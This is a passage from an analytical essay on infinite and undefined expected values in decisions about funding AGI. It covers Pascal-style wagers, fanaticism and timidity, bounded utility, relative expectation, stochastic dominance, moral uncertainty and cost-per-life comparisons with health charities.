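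Giving a probability of exactly zero to every environment that breaks the known laws of physics would also help. For someone unwilling to do that, an infinite or undefined expectation may result from being open-minded about very strange possibilities, whether or not AGI is one of the options.

Even when expected values are well defined, there may be no best choice. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example in which an agent should eventually take a certain action, but always does better by waiting one more step. Every plan to act has a definite value, but none is best, and an agent that keeps waiting never takes the action.

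### Infinity minus infinity

The problem so far has been that too many options have infinite expected value. A more serious problem arises when infinite gains and infinite losses are both possible, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. For example, removing all the even numbers from the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on leaves infinitely many, while removing every number above 10 leaves only ten, even though both remove infinitely many numbers.

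This subtraction can arise for AGI in two ways. If AGI has a 99.9% chance of producing infinite good and a 0.1% chance of producing infinite harm, its expected value is undefined despite the favourable odds. The subtraction can also arise without any harm, because the benefit of AGI is the difference in value between a world with it and a world without it. If the world without it also has any chance of infinite value, both expected values are infinite and their difference is undefined.

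*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows how unlimited harm could matter even as it becomes very unlikely. In its model, the fittest kind of AI program eventually makes up almost the whole population. But if the least fit kind can cause a catastrophe, even a small chance of one such program could make expected utility fall towards minus infinity. For example, if the chance of a catastrophe halved every generation while the possible damage tripled, expected harm would rise by half each time. The paper proves that expected utility can't fall without limit if fitness has an upper limit and the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and changes smoothly.

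In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), the philosopher Derek Leben applies Pascal's reasoning to the choice of whether to build AI. At first, this reasoning favors not building it, because if AI might destroy humanity, and this would be an infinite loss, then no finite benefit can justify the risk. Leben counts only risks above some threshold of plausibility. He thinks the risk from AI meets this threshold, but that the risk of a particle accelerator creating a black hole and destroying the Earth, which a chemist feared in 2008, may not.

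He then adds a second catastrophe that he also considers plausible, in which humanity dies out because it did not build AI and had no other way to survive some threat. Since each choice now has a possible infinite loss, he says the losses "cancel each other out", leaving only the finite benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty, disease and war. He therefore ultimately concludes that people should build it.

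The second catastrophe belongs in the calculation, but it doesn't cancel the first. Both options have an expected value of minus infinity, so the difference between them is undefined, not zero. Leben's method would also cancel a 50% risk of extinction against a 1% risk.

Finite values allow a comparison of the risk of extinction with and without AI, which the cancellation of infinite values prevents. Suppose extinction means the loss of the eight billion people alive today, with a probability of 10% if people build AI and 9% if they don't. Building it then leads to 80 million more expected deaths than not building it. If the probabilities are reversed, it leads to 80 million fewer. The finite benefits that Leben lists would decide the matter only if they were large compared with this difference. His wager can therefore favor either choice, depending on which risk is greater.

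### Undefined values without infinite outcomes

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the expected value of every option people have may be undefined even if the future is certain to have finite value. He begins with two games that philosophers have studied.

The Pasadena game uses the same coin tosses as the St Petersburg game, but gains alternate with losses. If the first head comes on toss *n*, the player wins 2ⁿ/*n* when *n* is odd and loses 2ⁿ/*n* when *n* is even. Multiplying each result by its probability gives

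1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

In this order the sum approaches 0.69. If two gains come before each loss, so that the sum begins 1 + ⅓ − ½ + ⅕ + ⅐ − ¼, it approaches 1.04. The terms can be reordered to approach any total. A probability distribution includes only the possible values and their probabilities, so it does not specify adding them by number of tosses, though that order may seem natural.

The Agnesi game can produce any number v, positive or negative. Its probability density is

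p(v) = 1/(π(1 + v²)),

which is symmetric about zero. Half of all results are between −1 and 1, but large results are common enough that the gains alone sum to infinity and so do the losses. It is tempting to say that they cancel and that the game is worth zero. That works if we count gains and losses up to the same size and then raise the limit. If we always count gains up to twice the size of the largest losses, the answer is 0.22 instead.

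Any nonzero chance of playing one of these games makes a prospect's expected value undefined. So the mere possibility that someone will play the Pasadena game for moral stakes might make the value of the future undefined. Wilkinson presents this argument but doesn't rely on it. People might know enough about physics, or about the games that actually get played, to give that possibility a probability of zero. It is also more reasonable to insist on a positive probability for every possible outcome than for every possible probability distribution.

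### Settlements that multiply

Wilkinson's main argument uses a model of life in the distant future, beyond the reach of our specific predictions. He supposes that life has spread into clusters, perhaps in different galaxies, that are too far apart for a disaster in one to affect another. Each cluster may die out or found a new cluster that will eventually be isolated too. Founding one is at least as likely as dying out. Total value is proportional to the number of *cluster-years*, which is the sum of the years that each cluster lasts. For simplicity, he gives an average cluster-year an equal chance of being good or bad.

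Suppose each cluster is always exactly as likely to found a new cluster as to die out, and measure time in average cluster lifetimes. Starting from one cluster, the chance that any remain after *t* lifetimes is 1/(1 + *t*). After 99 lifetimes, life has died out in 99% of cases. But the average number of clusters across all cases is still 1, because new clusters balance lost ones. The surviving 1% of cases must therefore have an average of 100 clusters each.

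Life survives for at least *t* lifetimes with a probability of about 1/*t*, and by then the total number of cluster-years is roughly proportional to *t*². The chance that the total exceeds *v* therefore falls in proportion to 1/√*v*. This is the tail rule with α = ½, so the expected number of cluster-years is infinite, even though life is certain to die out eventually and the total is always finite. If both good and bad futures are possible, the expected value is undefined.

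Wilkinson replaces the exact distribution with a simpler one that behaves in the same way, which he calls the *Aquila game*:

p(v) = a/(b + |v|^1.5)

where *a* and *b* are positive constants. If any model like this has a positive probability, every option that affects the future inherits its undefined value. Expected value theory then can't show that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing. It can't even show that two breakfast cereals are equally good when they lead to exactly the same prospects. Funding AGI has an undefined expected value too, so neither "infinitely valuable" nor "worth any cost" describes it correctly.

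The expected total can be infinite even without equal rates, which might look like a suspicious coincidence, because uncertainty about the rates is enough. When the rates are known and clusters die out faster than they multiply, the expected total is finite. If they multiply faster, there is a positive chance that life never ends, which would bring the infinite outcomes that Wilkinson sets aside. If the death rate exceeds the founding rate by a known amount *d* a year, the expected total is 1/*d* cluster-years. But if *d* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1%, the average of 1/*d* is infinite, because values very close to zero contribute so much.

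### Do physical limits rescue the expected value?

One objection Wilkinson considers to his model is that good and bad futures are unlikely to have exactly equal chances, since our descendants will presumably try to be happy. He agrees, but the expected value is still undefined with unequal chances, as long as the gains and the losses each sum to infinity.

Another objection is that a single event, such as some exotic physical process, might destroy every cluster at once. Then having more clusters would not make extinction arbitrarily unlikely. Wilkinson replies that such events may be physically impossible, and that even a small probability that they are impossible gives us a small probability of playing the Aquila game.

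One objection is that physical limits prevent the number of clusters from growing forever. Wilkinson accepts that this may be true, but thinks we don't know it, so we should give endless growth some positive probability. He adds that his model doesn't require endless growth, because an infinite total has probability zero in it.

His second point is correct but doesn't answer the objection. Every future in the model has a finite total, but there must be no upper limit on these totals. If the reachable universe has finite resources that can support life for only a finite time, the number of cluster-years has a cap B. Both sides of the distribution then stop at B, and the expected value is finite.

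The accelerating expansion of the universe makes this objection stronger. Wilkinson relies on it to protect the clusters by isolating them from one another, but it also puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. Under the standard model of cosmology, the clusters would eventually have nowhere new to settle. He mentions baby universes as a possible solution, but calls the science "far from settled".

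His argument therefore depends on his first reply, that the limits might be wrong, as does Sandberg and Manheim's concession. Anyone who gives that even a tiny probability and adds up good and bad without limit gets an undefined expected value. Someone who is certain of the limits avoids that result, but the cap still has an enormous effect. If B is 10⁴⁰ and good futures have a 51% chance, the expected value is 2% of 2 × 10²⁰, or 4 × 10¹⁸. With a 49% chance, it is −4 × 10¹⁸.

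Wilkinson thinks it would be absurd if no option were ever better than another, whether because all were equally good or because they couldn't be compared. He proposes an extension of expected value theory that can rank many of these prospects.

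## Ways to choose when expected values fail

Suppose a funder has $3 million to spend. A health charity would use it to save 1,000 lives for certain. An AGI project would have a one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) chance of creating a future worth V lives, and would otherwise achieve nothing. A funder who maximises expected value would choose the project if V is above 10¹⁵. If V is infinite, they would choose the project however many lives the charity could save.

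Most people would choose the charity. Philosophers have proposed several rules that allow this choice, and others that can compare options whose expected values are undefined, but all of these rules have serious drawbacks.

### The trilemma

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) explains why the drawbacks are so hard to avoid. In the paper's example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a great improvement. But after 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer.

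The devil could make the same offers to the funder, starting from 1,000 certain lives. After about 27,600 swaps, the chance of success would be one in a trillion, as it is for the AGI project. The funder can respond in three ways:

- Accept every swap. This leads to *fanaticism*, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. However good the certain option and however small the probability, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better.
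- Refuse a swap somewhere. This is *timidity*. At some point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- Agree that each swap is an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. This gives up *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Giving up transitivity can lose the funder money. If the funder prefers each ticket to the one before, but also prefers the first to the last, the devil can charge a small fee for every swap, including the one back to the first. The funder ends up with the original ticket and less money.

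Beckstead and Thomas have a second argument against timidity, which may seem the most natural response. It starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change improves the rescue so that it would save 10,000, but with a 1% failure rate, in which case it saves 999. The new rescue is almost certainly ten times as good, and at worst it saves one fewer life. After 1,000 changes of this kind, the rescue saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with a probability of 9.9% and nobody otherwise. Anyone following a timid rule must reject some series of changes like this one, even though each change looks clearly worthwhile.

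The prizes in both arguments are far larger than physics seems to allow. Getting from 1,000 lives to 4 × 10⁴⁰, Sandberg and Manheim's generous figure for the galaxy, takes fewer than 38 tenfold increases. Each swap would have to cut the chance roughly in half to bring it down to one in a trillion in so few steps. Refusing a tenfold prize at half the chance is much less absurd. The trilemma is therefore weaker for someone certain of the physical limits, but anyone with some doubt about them still faces it.

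### Bounded utility

One timid rule is to maximise expected utility, using a measure of utility that has a highest possible level. A simple example is

u(x) = x/(x + K)

where x is the number of lives and K is the number that brings half the maximum utility. Utility approaches 1 as x rises, and an infinite benefit has a utility of exactly 1.

If K is 10 billion, saving 1,000 lives has a utility of about 10⁻⁷. The project's expected utility is at most 10⁻¹², however large V is, so the charity's is at least 100,000 times as high. Large stakes still matter up to a limit, so the funder would choose a project over the charity if it had more than a one in 10 million chance of a sufficiently vast benefit. The rule also deals with the St Petersburg game and the undefined cases, because the expected value of a bounded quantity is always finite.

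However, the answer depends on K, which nobody knows how to measure. If K is 10²⁰, the utility of saving 1,000 lives is only 10⁻¹⁷, and the project has the higher expected utility if V is large.

The choice can also depend on people whom the funder can't affect. Suppose astronomers discover that 10¹⁶ happy lives have taken place in distant galaxies. With K at 10 billion, the world is now so close to maximum utility that 1,000 more lives add only about 10⁻¹⁹. A vast benefit could still add 10⁻⁶, but the project's tiny chance of producing it reduces the expected gain to 10⁻¹⁸. The project is now ten times better than the charity, although neither has changed. Some other bounded formulas avoid this reversal, but Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid rule depends on distant events in some similar way.

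Bounded utility also implies extreme caution in ordinary gambles. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to their maximum utility. One coin toss would give them either those years or an hour of misery. Another would give them either 10⁸⁰ happy years or an hour and one second of misery. They may have to prefer the first toss, because the extra second of misery matters more to them than the extra happy years.

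A bound also doesn't rule out all long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was good, but can't exclude a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. If the past was good, the world's value is already near the maximum, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. Under this rule, the citizens might therefore do better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, instead of helping everyone alive.

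### Ignoring small probabilities

Another response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and philosophers now call it *Nicolausian discounting*. If the funder ignores every outcome less likely than one in a billion, the AGI project is worthless even if its benefit would be infinite.

Taken literally, this rule also makes the charity worthless. The 1,000 people could live their lives in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below one in a billion, so the rule ignores every one of these outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas therefore describe a better version, *tail discounting*. The funder ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the most extreme ones at each end, up to a combined probability equal to the threshold, except to break ties.

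This version still has strange results near the threshold. Saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than saving one life with a probability just above it. And if the AGI project's chance were slightly more than one in a billion, some finite V would again make the project better than any given certain good.

Hájek and Jackson describe a case that shows how hard it is to choose the right threshold for ignoring small probabilities. A warlord has a medicine that could save millions of people, and she will release it if you give her your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Many people would pay her but refuse Pascal's mugger, though both chances are tiny. Hájek and Jackson also cite the philosopher Petra Kosonen's argument that ignoring small probabilities leaves people open to a series of bets that together are certain to lose them money.

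The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends thresholds on the grounds that people can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any reasonable rule must let them treat probabilities close to zero as zero. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) replies that the same allowance would apply to the threshold itself. A person who may ignore chances below one in a billion could then ignore chances below two in a billion, then three, and eventually chances of any size.

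For AGI, the more important question is which probability to compare with the threshold. In the running case, the vast future is possible only if the project succeeds. A real donation is more likely to slightly change the probability of a vast future that could happen anyway. Suppose the probability is 10% without the donation and 10% plus 10⁻¹² with it. The vast future is then far too likely to be in the tail, so tail discounting doesn't reduce the 10⁻¹² × V that the donation adds to the expected value.

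A threshold therefore removes the large stakes from the decision only if the funder applies it to the difference the donation makes. In that case, a million funders could each ignore a one in a trillion improvement, even though together they could raise the chance of a vast future by one in a million. According to a summary of her paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen also argues that people who discount small probabilities can still care about the far future.

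### Aversion to risk

Perhaps the funder prefers the charity just because they dislike risk. In the most common theory of risk aversion, each extra life adds less utility than the one before. For example, if utility is the square root of the number of lives, the charity's utility is √1,000, or about 32, and the project's expected utility is 10⁻¹² × √V. The funder would then prefer the project only if V were above 10²⁷, instead of 10¹⁵.

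The philosopher Lara Buchak has a different theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, in which a cautious person gives a good outcome less weight than its probability. If the weight is the square of the probability, the project's chance counts as 10⁻²⁴, and V must again be above 10²⁷.

Both kinds of caution mean that V must be larger to justify the gamble, but 4 × 10⁴⁰ is still large enough. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, some finite prize will always be large enough to justify it unless utility has a limit. A funder could instead weight the prize by the fourth power of its probability, which would make the charity better even against 4 × 10⁴⁰ lives. But an even chance would then have a weight of only 1/16, so the funder would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than take a 50% chance of saving 15,000.

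Wilkinson notes that attitudes to risk could also solve the problem of undefined expected values. In his Aquila game, which models a future that may be hugely good or hugely bad, the chance of a result larger than *v* in size falls in proportion to 1/√*v*. Expected utility is finite if utility rises with the fourth root of gains and falls with the fourth root of losses, though square roots would not be enough. However, this rule can favour risking a greater harm to avoid a certain one. The fourth root of 1,000 is 5.6, and half the fourth root of 10,000 is 5, so under this rule an even chance of 10,000 deaths is better than 1,000 certain deaths.

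### The defence of fanaticism

Since every timid rule has such results, Wilkinson argues that fanaticism may be the least bad option. His main example resembles the running case. A donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or to research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible, in a version of Dyson's scheme for endless thought. Wilkinson's intuition favours the malaria charity, but he doesn't think anyone should trust that intuition.

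His reason is that people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than an operation with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure themselves against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat 1% as zero, their reaction to one in a trillion is poor evidence. This is a reason to give the intuition less weight, but it doesn't show that the opposite is true.

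Another objection, from the philosopher Bradley Monton, is that a person lives only once and will almost certainly never see a long shot succeed. Wilkinson replies that so many people make decisions that if they all take good long shots, some will eventually pay off. This is plausible for independent gambles, but whether the positronium research pays off depends on the same laws of physics for every donor.

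Wilkinson argues for fanaticism by describing what people must accept if they reject it. They may have to rank two gambles differently when only the scale changes. With bounded utility and K at 10 billion, an even chance of saving three lives is better than certainly saving one, but if both numbers of lives are a trillion times larger, the certain option is better. He also argues that their choices must depend on remote events, even those in ancient Egypt, and that they often can't rank two options the way they know they would if they learned more.

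In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that a complete rejection of fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles: that "better than" never runs in a circle, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. He adds that a positive argument for even a weak version of fanaticism needs more contentious premises. Someone who thinks physics allows a best possible outcome can reject his third principle.

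Fanaticism also has problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic can face a game like the St Petersburg game that is better than every prize it could give. Whatever the fanatic wins, they would give it up for another turn. This conflicts with the principle that an option is better than a second option if it is better than every possible result of the second.

A fanatic is also likely to care only about infinity. If a tiny chance of some finite prize is better than any certain good, so is the same chance of an infinite prize. With one more weak assumption, any increase in the chance of infinite value, however small, matters more than any finite benefit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine people in the far future who can either build an excellent society or search for a way to create infinite value. These people are almost sure, correctly, that the search is hopeless. If they are fanatics,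 they will probably keep putting nearly all their resources into it as long as they are not completely certain it will fail.

Beckstead and Thomas accept that the practical difference today might be small, because helping humanity to survive and flourish could be the best way to pursue both finite and infinite value. But the reasons for acting would still be odd. For example, the main reason not to smoke might be that a longer life gives someone more time to discover a way to make it infinitely good.

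Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines one of Wilkinson's arguments and a similar one by Beckstead and Thomas. Hájek and Jackson report that Russell calls the situation "unstable", since some plausible principles support fanaticism and others count against it. That seems right. Wilkinson's defence shows that rejecting fanaticism means giving up some plausible principles, but a funder who chooses the charity is not making an obvious mistake.

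### Comparing options by their differences

Fanaticism provides no way to compare options whose expected values are undefined, but it can help to compare them directly. Suppose option A pays X, the prize in a St Petersburg game, and option B pays X + 1 on the same coin tosses. B then pays more than A however the coins land.

| Toss with the first head | Probability | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
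| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| *n* | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ + 1 | 1 |

Neither option has a finite expected value, and subtracting one from the other gives infinity minus infinity. But B is plainly better, because it pays 1 more whatever happens. Taking the difference first and then averaging gives

½ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ⅛ × 1 + … = 1.

The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed this method in 2008 and called it *relative expectation*. The same reasoning works if X is the value of the whole future and its expected value is undefined. If the funder does nothing, the total value is X. If the charity saves 1,000 lives without changing the chances for the distant future, the total is X + 1,000. The relative expectation is 1,000, so funding the charity is better than doing nothing, which ordinary expected value theory could not establish.

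A stronger version, by Colyvan and Hájek and by Christopher Meacham, also covers options that depend on different coin tosses. It matches the worst result of one option with the worst of the other, the median with the median, and so on:

relative expectation = ∫ [v_A(P) − v_B(P)] dP, taken from 0 to 1

where v_A(P) is the value that option A has a probability P of not exceeding. Two options with exactly the same chances always come out equal.

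But Wilkinson shows that this method fails on many realistic choices. Suppose the AGI project makes humanity slightly more likely to survive into a distant future, which may be hugely good or hugely bad. The two options now differ in their chance of facing X. Their extreme results no longer match, and the gains and losses in the differences each add up to infinity. Relative expectation therefore can't compare options with different extinction risks, which is the comparison many AGI funders want to make.

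Kenny Easwaran's *weak expectation* is the number that a game's average result is very likely to be close to after many plays. The Pasadena game's weak expectation is 0.69, but the Aquila game has none. Over many plays of the Aquila game, the largest result tends to outweigh all the others, so the average of 100 plays is about 100 times as spread out as a single play. Adding 1,000 lives to the game doesn't give it a weak expectation, so under this rule the funder can't say whether the charity is better than nothing.

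Easwaran later proposed a *principal value*, which counts only gains and losses up to a limit, the same for both, and then raises that limit. The Aquila game has a principal value of zero. Meacham's *difference minimizing theory* in effect combines principal value with relative expectation. Wilkinson agrees that Meacham's theory can handle choices that affect extinction.

### Wilkinson's extension

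Wilkinson prefers a similar rule, *invariant value*. It ranks an option's possible results from worst to best, cuts off the same small share ε at each end, and takes the expected value of what remains. The invariant value is the limit of this expected value as ε shrinks to zero. To compare two options, he applies the same cuts to the differences between them.

A simplified version of the Aquila game shows how this works. Suppose the future is good with probability *g* and bad otherwise, and that its size, in lives, is above *v* with probability 1/√*v* for every *v* of at least 1. The value that only a share *x* of futures exceed is then (*g*/*x*)². Adding up the good results from *x* = ε to *x* = *g* gives *g*²/ε − *g*, and the bad results work in the same way. The total is

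*g*²/ε − *g* − [(1 − *g*)²/ε − (1 − *g*)] = (2*g* − 1)(1/ε − 1).

If good and bad futures are equally likely, this is zero for every ε, so the future has an invariant value of zero. Suppose that the AGI project would raise the chance of a good future from ½ to ½ + 10⁻¹², while the charity would add 1,000 lives for certain.

| Share ε cut off at each end | Gain from the project, in lives | Gain from the charity, in lives |
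|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.002 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 200 million | 1,000 |

As ε shrinks, the project's advantage grows without limit, so the project is better. It overtakes the charity only when the calculation includes the most extreme two in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) results at each end. The project would also beat saving any finite number of lives for certain, because its gain eventually exceeds every finite number.

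This repair restores comparisons but makes the large stakes decisive. Wilkinson accepts that some attempts to improve the long-term future become "in effect, infinitely valuable", and suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has a similar result. This doesn't mean the funder should support AGI, because if the project would lower the chance of a good future by even 10⁻¹², the rule makes it worse than any finite loss. The decision then depends on whether the project slightly raises or slightly lowers that chance, which is often the hardest thing to know about an AGI project.

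Wilkinson's rule has two further problems. It violates *independence*, the principle that if A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C with the same odds. Its equal cuts at each end may also be arbitrary, since cutting one end faster can change the answer. Wilkinson replies that only equal cuts give every symmetric gamble the value at its centre. He also warns that even this rule might fail for more complicated models of the future.

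### Stochastic dominance

A more cautious approach uses only a principle that almost everyone accepts, which is to reject any option that is stochastically dominated by another. Option A *stochastically dominates* option B if, for every level of value, A is at least as likely as B to reach it, and for some level A is more likely. Tarsney has proposed building a general theory of choice on this principle.

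Dominance alone doesn't settle the running case, because the charity is far more likely to save at least 500 lives, but only the project could save a million. Tarsney's approach also accounts for *background uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about how much value the world contains regardless of what the funder does. Including it can settle choices that otherwise seem undecided.

For example, compare a certain gain of 1 with an even chance of gaining 3. Suppose the background value is symmetric about zero, and the chance that it is more than *x* below zero is ½e^(−*x*/*s*), where *s* measures the spread. The certain gain multiplies the chance of a very low total by e^(−1/*s*), and the gamble multiplies it by ½ + ½e^(−3/*s*). If *s* is about 2.1 or more, the gamble's multiplier is no higher than the certain gain's, and the gamble is also at least as likely to reach every other total. The gamble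 therefore dominates, so even a very cautious person should take it.

In the running case, the AGI project nearly always fails, so it multiplies the chance of a very low total by at least 1 − 10⁻¹², however large V is. The charity multiplies that chance by e^(−1,000/*s*), so the project can dominate only if *s* is at least about 10¹⁵ lives. If *s* is a billion lives, dominance can require the funder to take gambles that have a big enough prize and more than about a one-in-a-million chance of success. The project's chance is only 10⁻¹², and neither option dominates the other, so the funder may choose either.

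This treatment of small probabilities is attractive because the cut-off comes from the funder's own background uncertainty rather than a chosen threshold. But it depends on the shape of that uncertainty. If the background were normal (bell-shaped), the project would never dominate, because very low totals become rare too quickly. The background must also be independent of the project. Someone who takes a future of 10⁴⁰ lives seriously may well have a background spread far above 10¹⁵, but much of that uncertainty probably concerns the same future that AGI would affect.

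### Uncertainty about ethics

A funder may also be unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose they give 90% credence to a theory with bounded value and 10% to the total view, on which every extra happy life adds the same amount of value. One approach is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness* by multiplying each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest total.

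If V is 4 × 10⁴⁰, the project is worth 4 × 10²⁸ lives on the total view. A 10% credence in that view contributes 4 × 10²⁷ lives, which is far more than enough to favor the project. A credence of about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ would be enough. If V is infinite, any positive credence is enough, but giving some credence to a second theory on which AGI could be infinitely bad would make the total undefined.

Beckstead and Thomas prove a more general result. Suppose that every theory the funder takes seriously maximises expected utility, that the funder does too, and that the funder prefers an option whenever one theory favours it and none opposes it. The funder's utility must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utilities:

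u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

with every weight above zero. If one of the theories has no upper limit, the sum has none either, and the funder must be a fanatic. Bounded utility is therefore no protection for a funder who is merely fairly sure of it.

The funder could follow only the theory in which they have the most credence, and would then choose the charity. But this rule could lead them to follow a theory with 30% credence even when all the others favor the same alternative.

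Another way is to bargain, as in the moral parliament that Sandberg and Manheim mention. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the funder's credence in it. A standard formula for fair bargains, due to the mathematician John Nash, shows how they might divide the money. Let *s* be the share of the budget that goes to the AGI project. Suppose the bounded theory's gain is proportional to the charity's share, 1 − *s*, and the total view's gain is proportional to *sV*. The bargain is the value of *s* that maximises

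(1 − *s*)^0.9 × (*sV*)^0.1 = V^0.1 × (1 − *s*)^0.9 × *s*^0.1.

V only multiplies the whole expression by a constant, so it doesn't affect the best choice of *s*, which is 0.1. The project gets $300,000 whether V is a million or 4 × 10⁴⁰. If the benefit is infinite, the funder can set the total view's best possible result to 1 and get the same answer.

In a single choice like this one, the size of the stakes therefore has no effect on the outcome of bargaining, even when it should. Bargaining works better over many choices, because delegates can concede questions that matter little to their theory in return for support on others. The calculation above also assumes that nobody would get anything if the delegates failed to agree. If each side would instead control its own share of the money, the bargain could be different.

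## AI in cost-effectiveness estimates

For work on AI, a funder can estimate the difference that each dollar makes with this formula:

benefit per dollar = (change in the outcome × value at stake) / cost

The grant might change the probability of a good outcome, its timing, or how good it is. The value at stake is the difference in value between the outcomes the grant makes more likely and those it makes less likely.

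### Two AI projects and a health charity

Suppose every million dollars spent on project A raises the chance of a good outcome from AI by 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, and every million spent on project B raises it by 10⁻¹⁰. If V lives depend on that outcome, a million dollars saves 10⁻⁹ × V expected lives through A and 10⁻¹⁰ × V through B. A saves ten times as many expected lives for every finite V, so a funder choosing between the two doesn't need to know V.

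If V is infinite, the cost per expected life is zero for both projects. A funder comparing them by ordinary expected value then can't use the one fact they have, that A is ten times as effective.

V does matter when an AI project is compared with something other than AI. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, estimates that saving a life costs $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with cash incentives for vaccination and $5,500 with mosquito nets. GiveWell also estimates that the $1.45 billion it directed to these charities between 2009 and 2024 will save about 340,000 lives, or one for every $4,300. At the costs listed for each charity, a million dollars would save between 182 lives (mosquito nets) and 286 lives (vitamin A supplements). Project A matches mosquito nets only if V is at least 1.8 × 10¹¹, and vitamin A supplements only if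 V is at least 2.9 × 10¹¹. For project B, V must be ten times as large.

| Lives at stake | Cost per expected life, project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (everyone alive today) | $125,000 | $1.25 million |
| 2 × 10¹¹ | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| 10¹³ | $100 | $1,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 cents | $1 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0 |

If only people alive today count, A costs 23 to 36 times as much per life as the health charities. The case for A over those charities therefore depends on counting future generations.

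The evidence for A is also weaker. GiveWell relies on many studies of what nets and medicines do, but nobody can observe a one-in-a-billion change in the probability of an event that happens once. The figure for A would have to come from a chain of judgements, and a tenfold error in that chain would be enough to make A no better than B.

### Making AGI happen, sooner, or go well

AI spending can make AGI more likely to happen at all, make it happen sooner, or make it go better. A single grant may do all three, but these effects differ greatly in value.

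Suppose a future with good AGI is worth 100, a future without AGI is worth 40, and a catastrophe caused by AGI is worth zero. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that people will build AGI, and that each future's value is spread evenly over a million years. The results depend on the chance that AGI goes well.

| What the grant does | Gain if AGI has a 70% chance of going well | Gain if the chance is 30% |
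|---|---|---|
| Makes AGI one percentage point more likely to happen | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Makes AGI one percentage point more likely to go well | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Brings a certain AGI forward by a month | 0.0000025 | −0.0000008 |

At 70%, AGI is worth 70 on average, or 30 more than a future without it. A grant that brings AGI forward by a month adds only one month's share of that 30, or one twelve-millionth, because people would have received the rest anyway. At 30%, AGI is worse on average than no AGI, so making it more likely or bringing it forward does harm.

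The benefit of bringing AGI forward is more concrete when measured in lives saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of people who die each day at 170,000, or about two a second. On the very optimistic assumption that AGI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, bringing it forward by a month would save about five million people, far fewer than everyone who would ever benefit from AGI. To match a charity that saves a life for $4,500, a million dollars would have to bring AGI forward by about two minutes. If the same spending raised the risk of human extinction by more than one in 36 million, the expected deaths among people alive today would exceed the lives saved.

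Even a month of safe progress is not always a gain. In Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the value of the future is the area under a curve of how well humanity is doing at each moment, and the value of an action is the area between the old curve and the new one. Now suppose that all progress moves forward by a year, the thought experiment in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). If v(t) is the height of the curve at time *t* and humanity would have ended at time T, there are two cases:

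- If humanity still ends at T, the change in value is ∫v(t)dt from T to T + 1, minus ∫v(t)dt from 0 to 1. Humanity skips a year like the present one and gains a more advanced year at the end.
- If the end also comes a year sooner, the change is just −∫v(t)dt from 0 to 1. Humanity loses a year and gains nothing.

An asteroid would arrive on the same date however advanced humanity was, but a catastrophe caused by an invention would come sooner if the invention did. Ord concludes that the value of advancing progress depends crucially on which kind of ending humanity faces. Because little is known about that, he suggests studying the question or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. For AI, this could mean speeding up safety research relative to capability research.

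### Delay against risk

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argues that safety matters far more than speed even if delay has an immense cost. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has 10¹³ stars, that a computer around each could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support

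10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated lives at once. Each century of delay therefore loses about 10³⁸ potential lives. Bostrom gives this as roughly 10²⁹ a second, though the division comes to 3 × 10²⁸. With ordinary biological people, at ten billion to a star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

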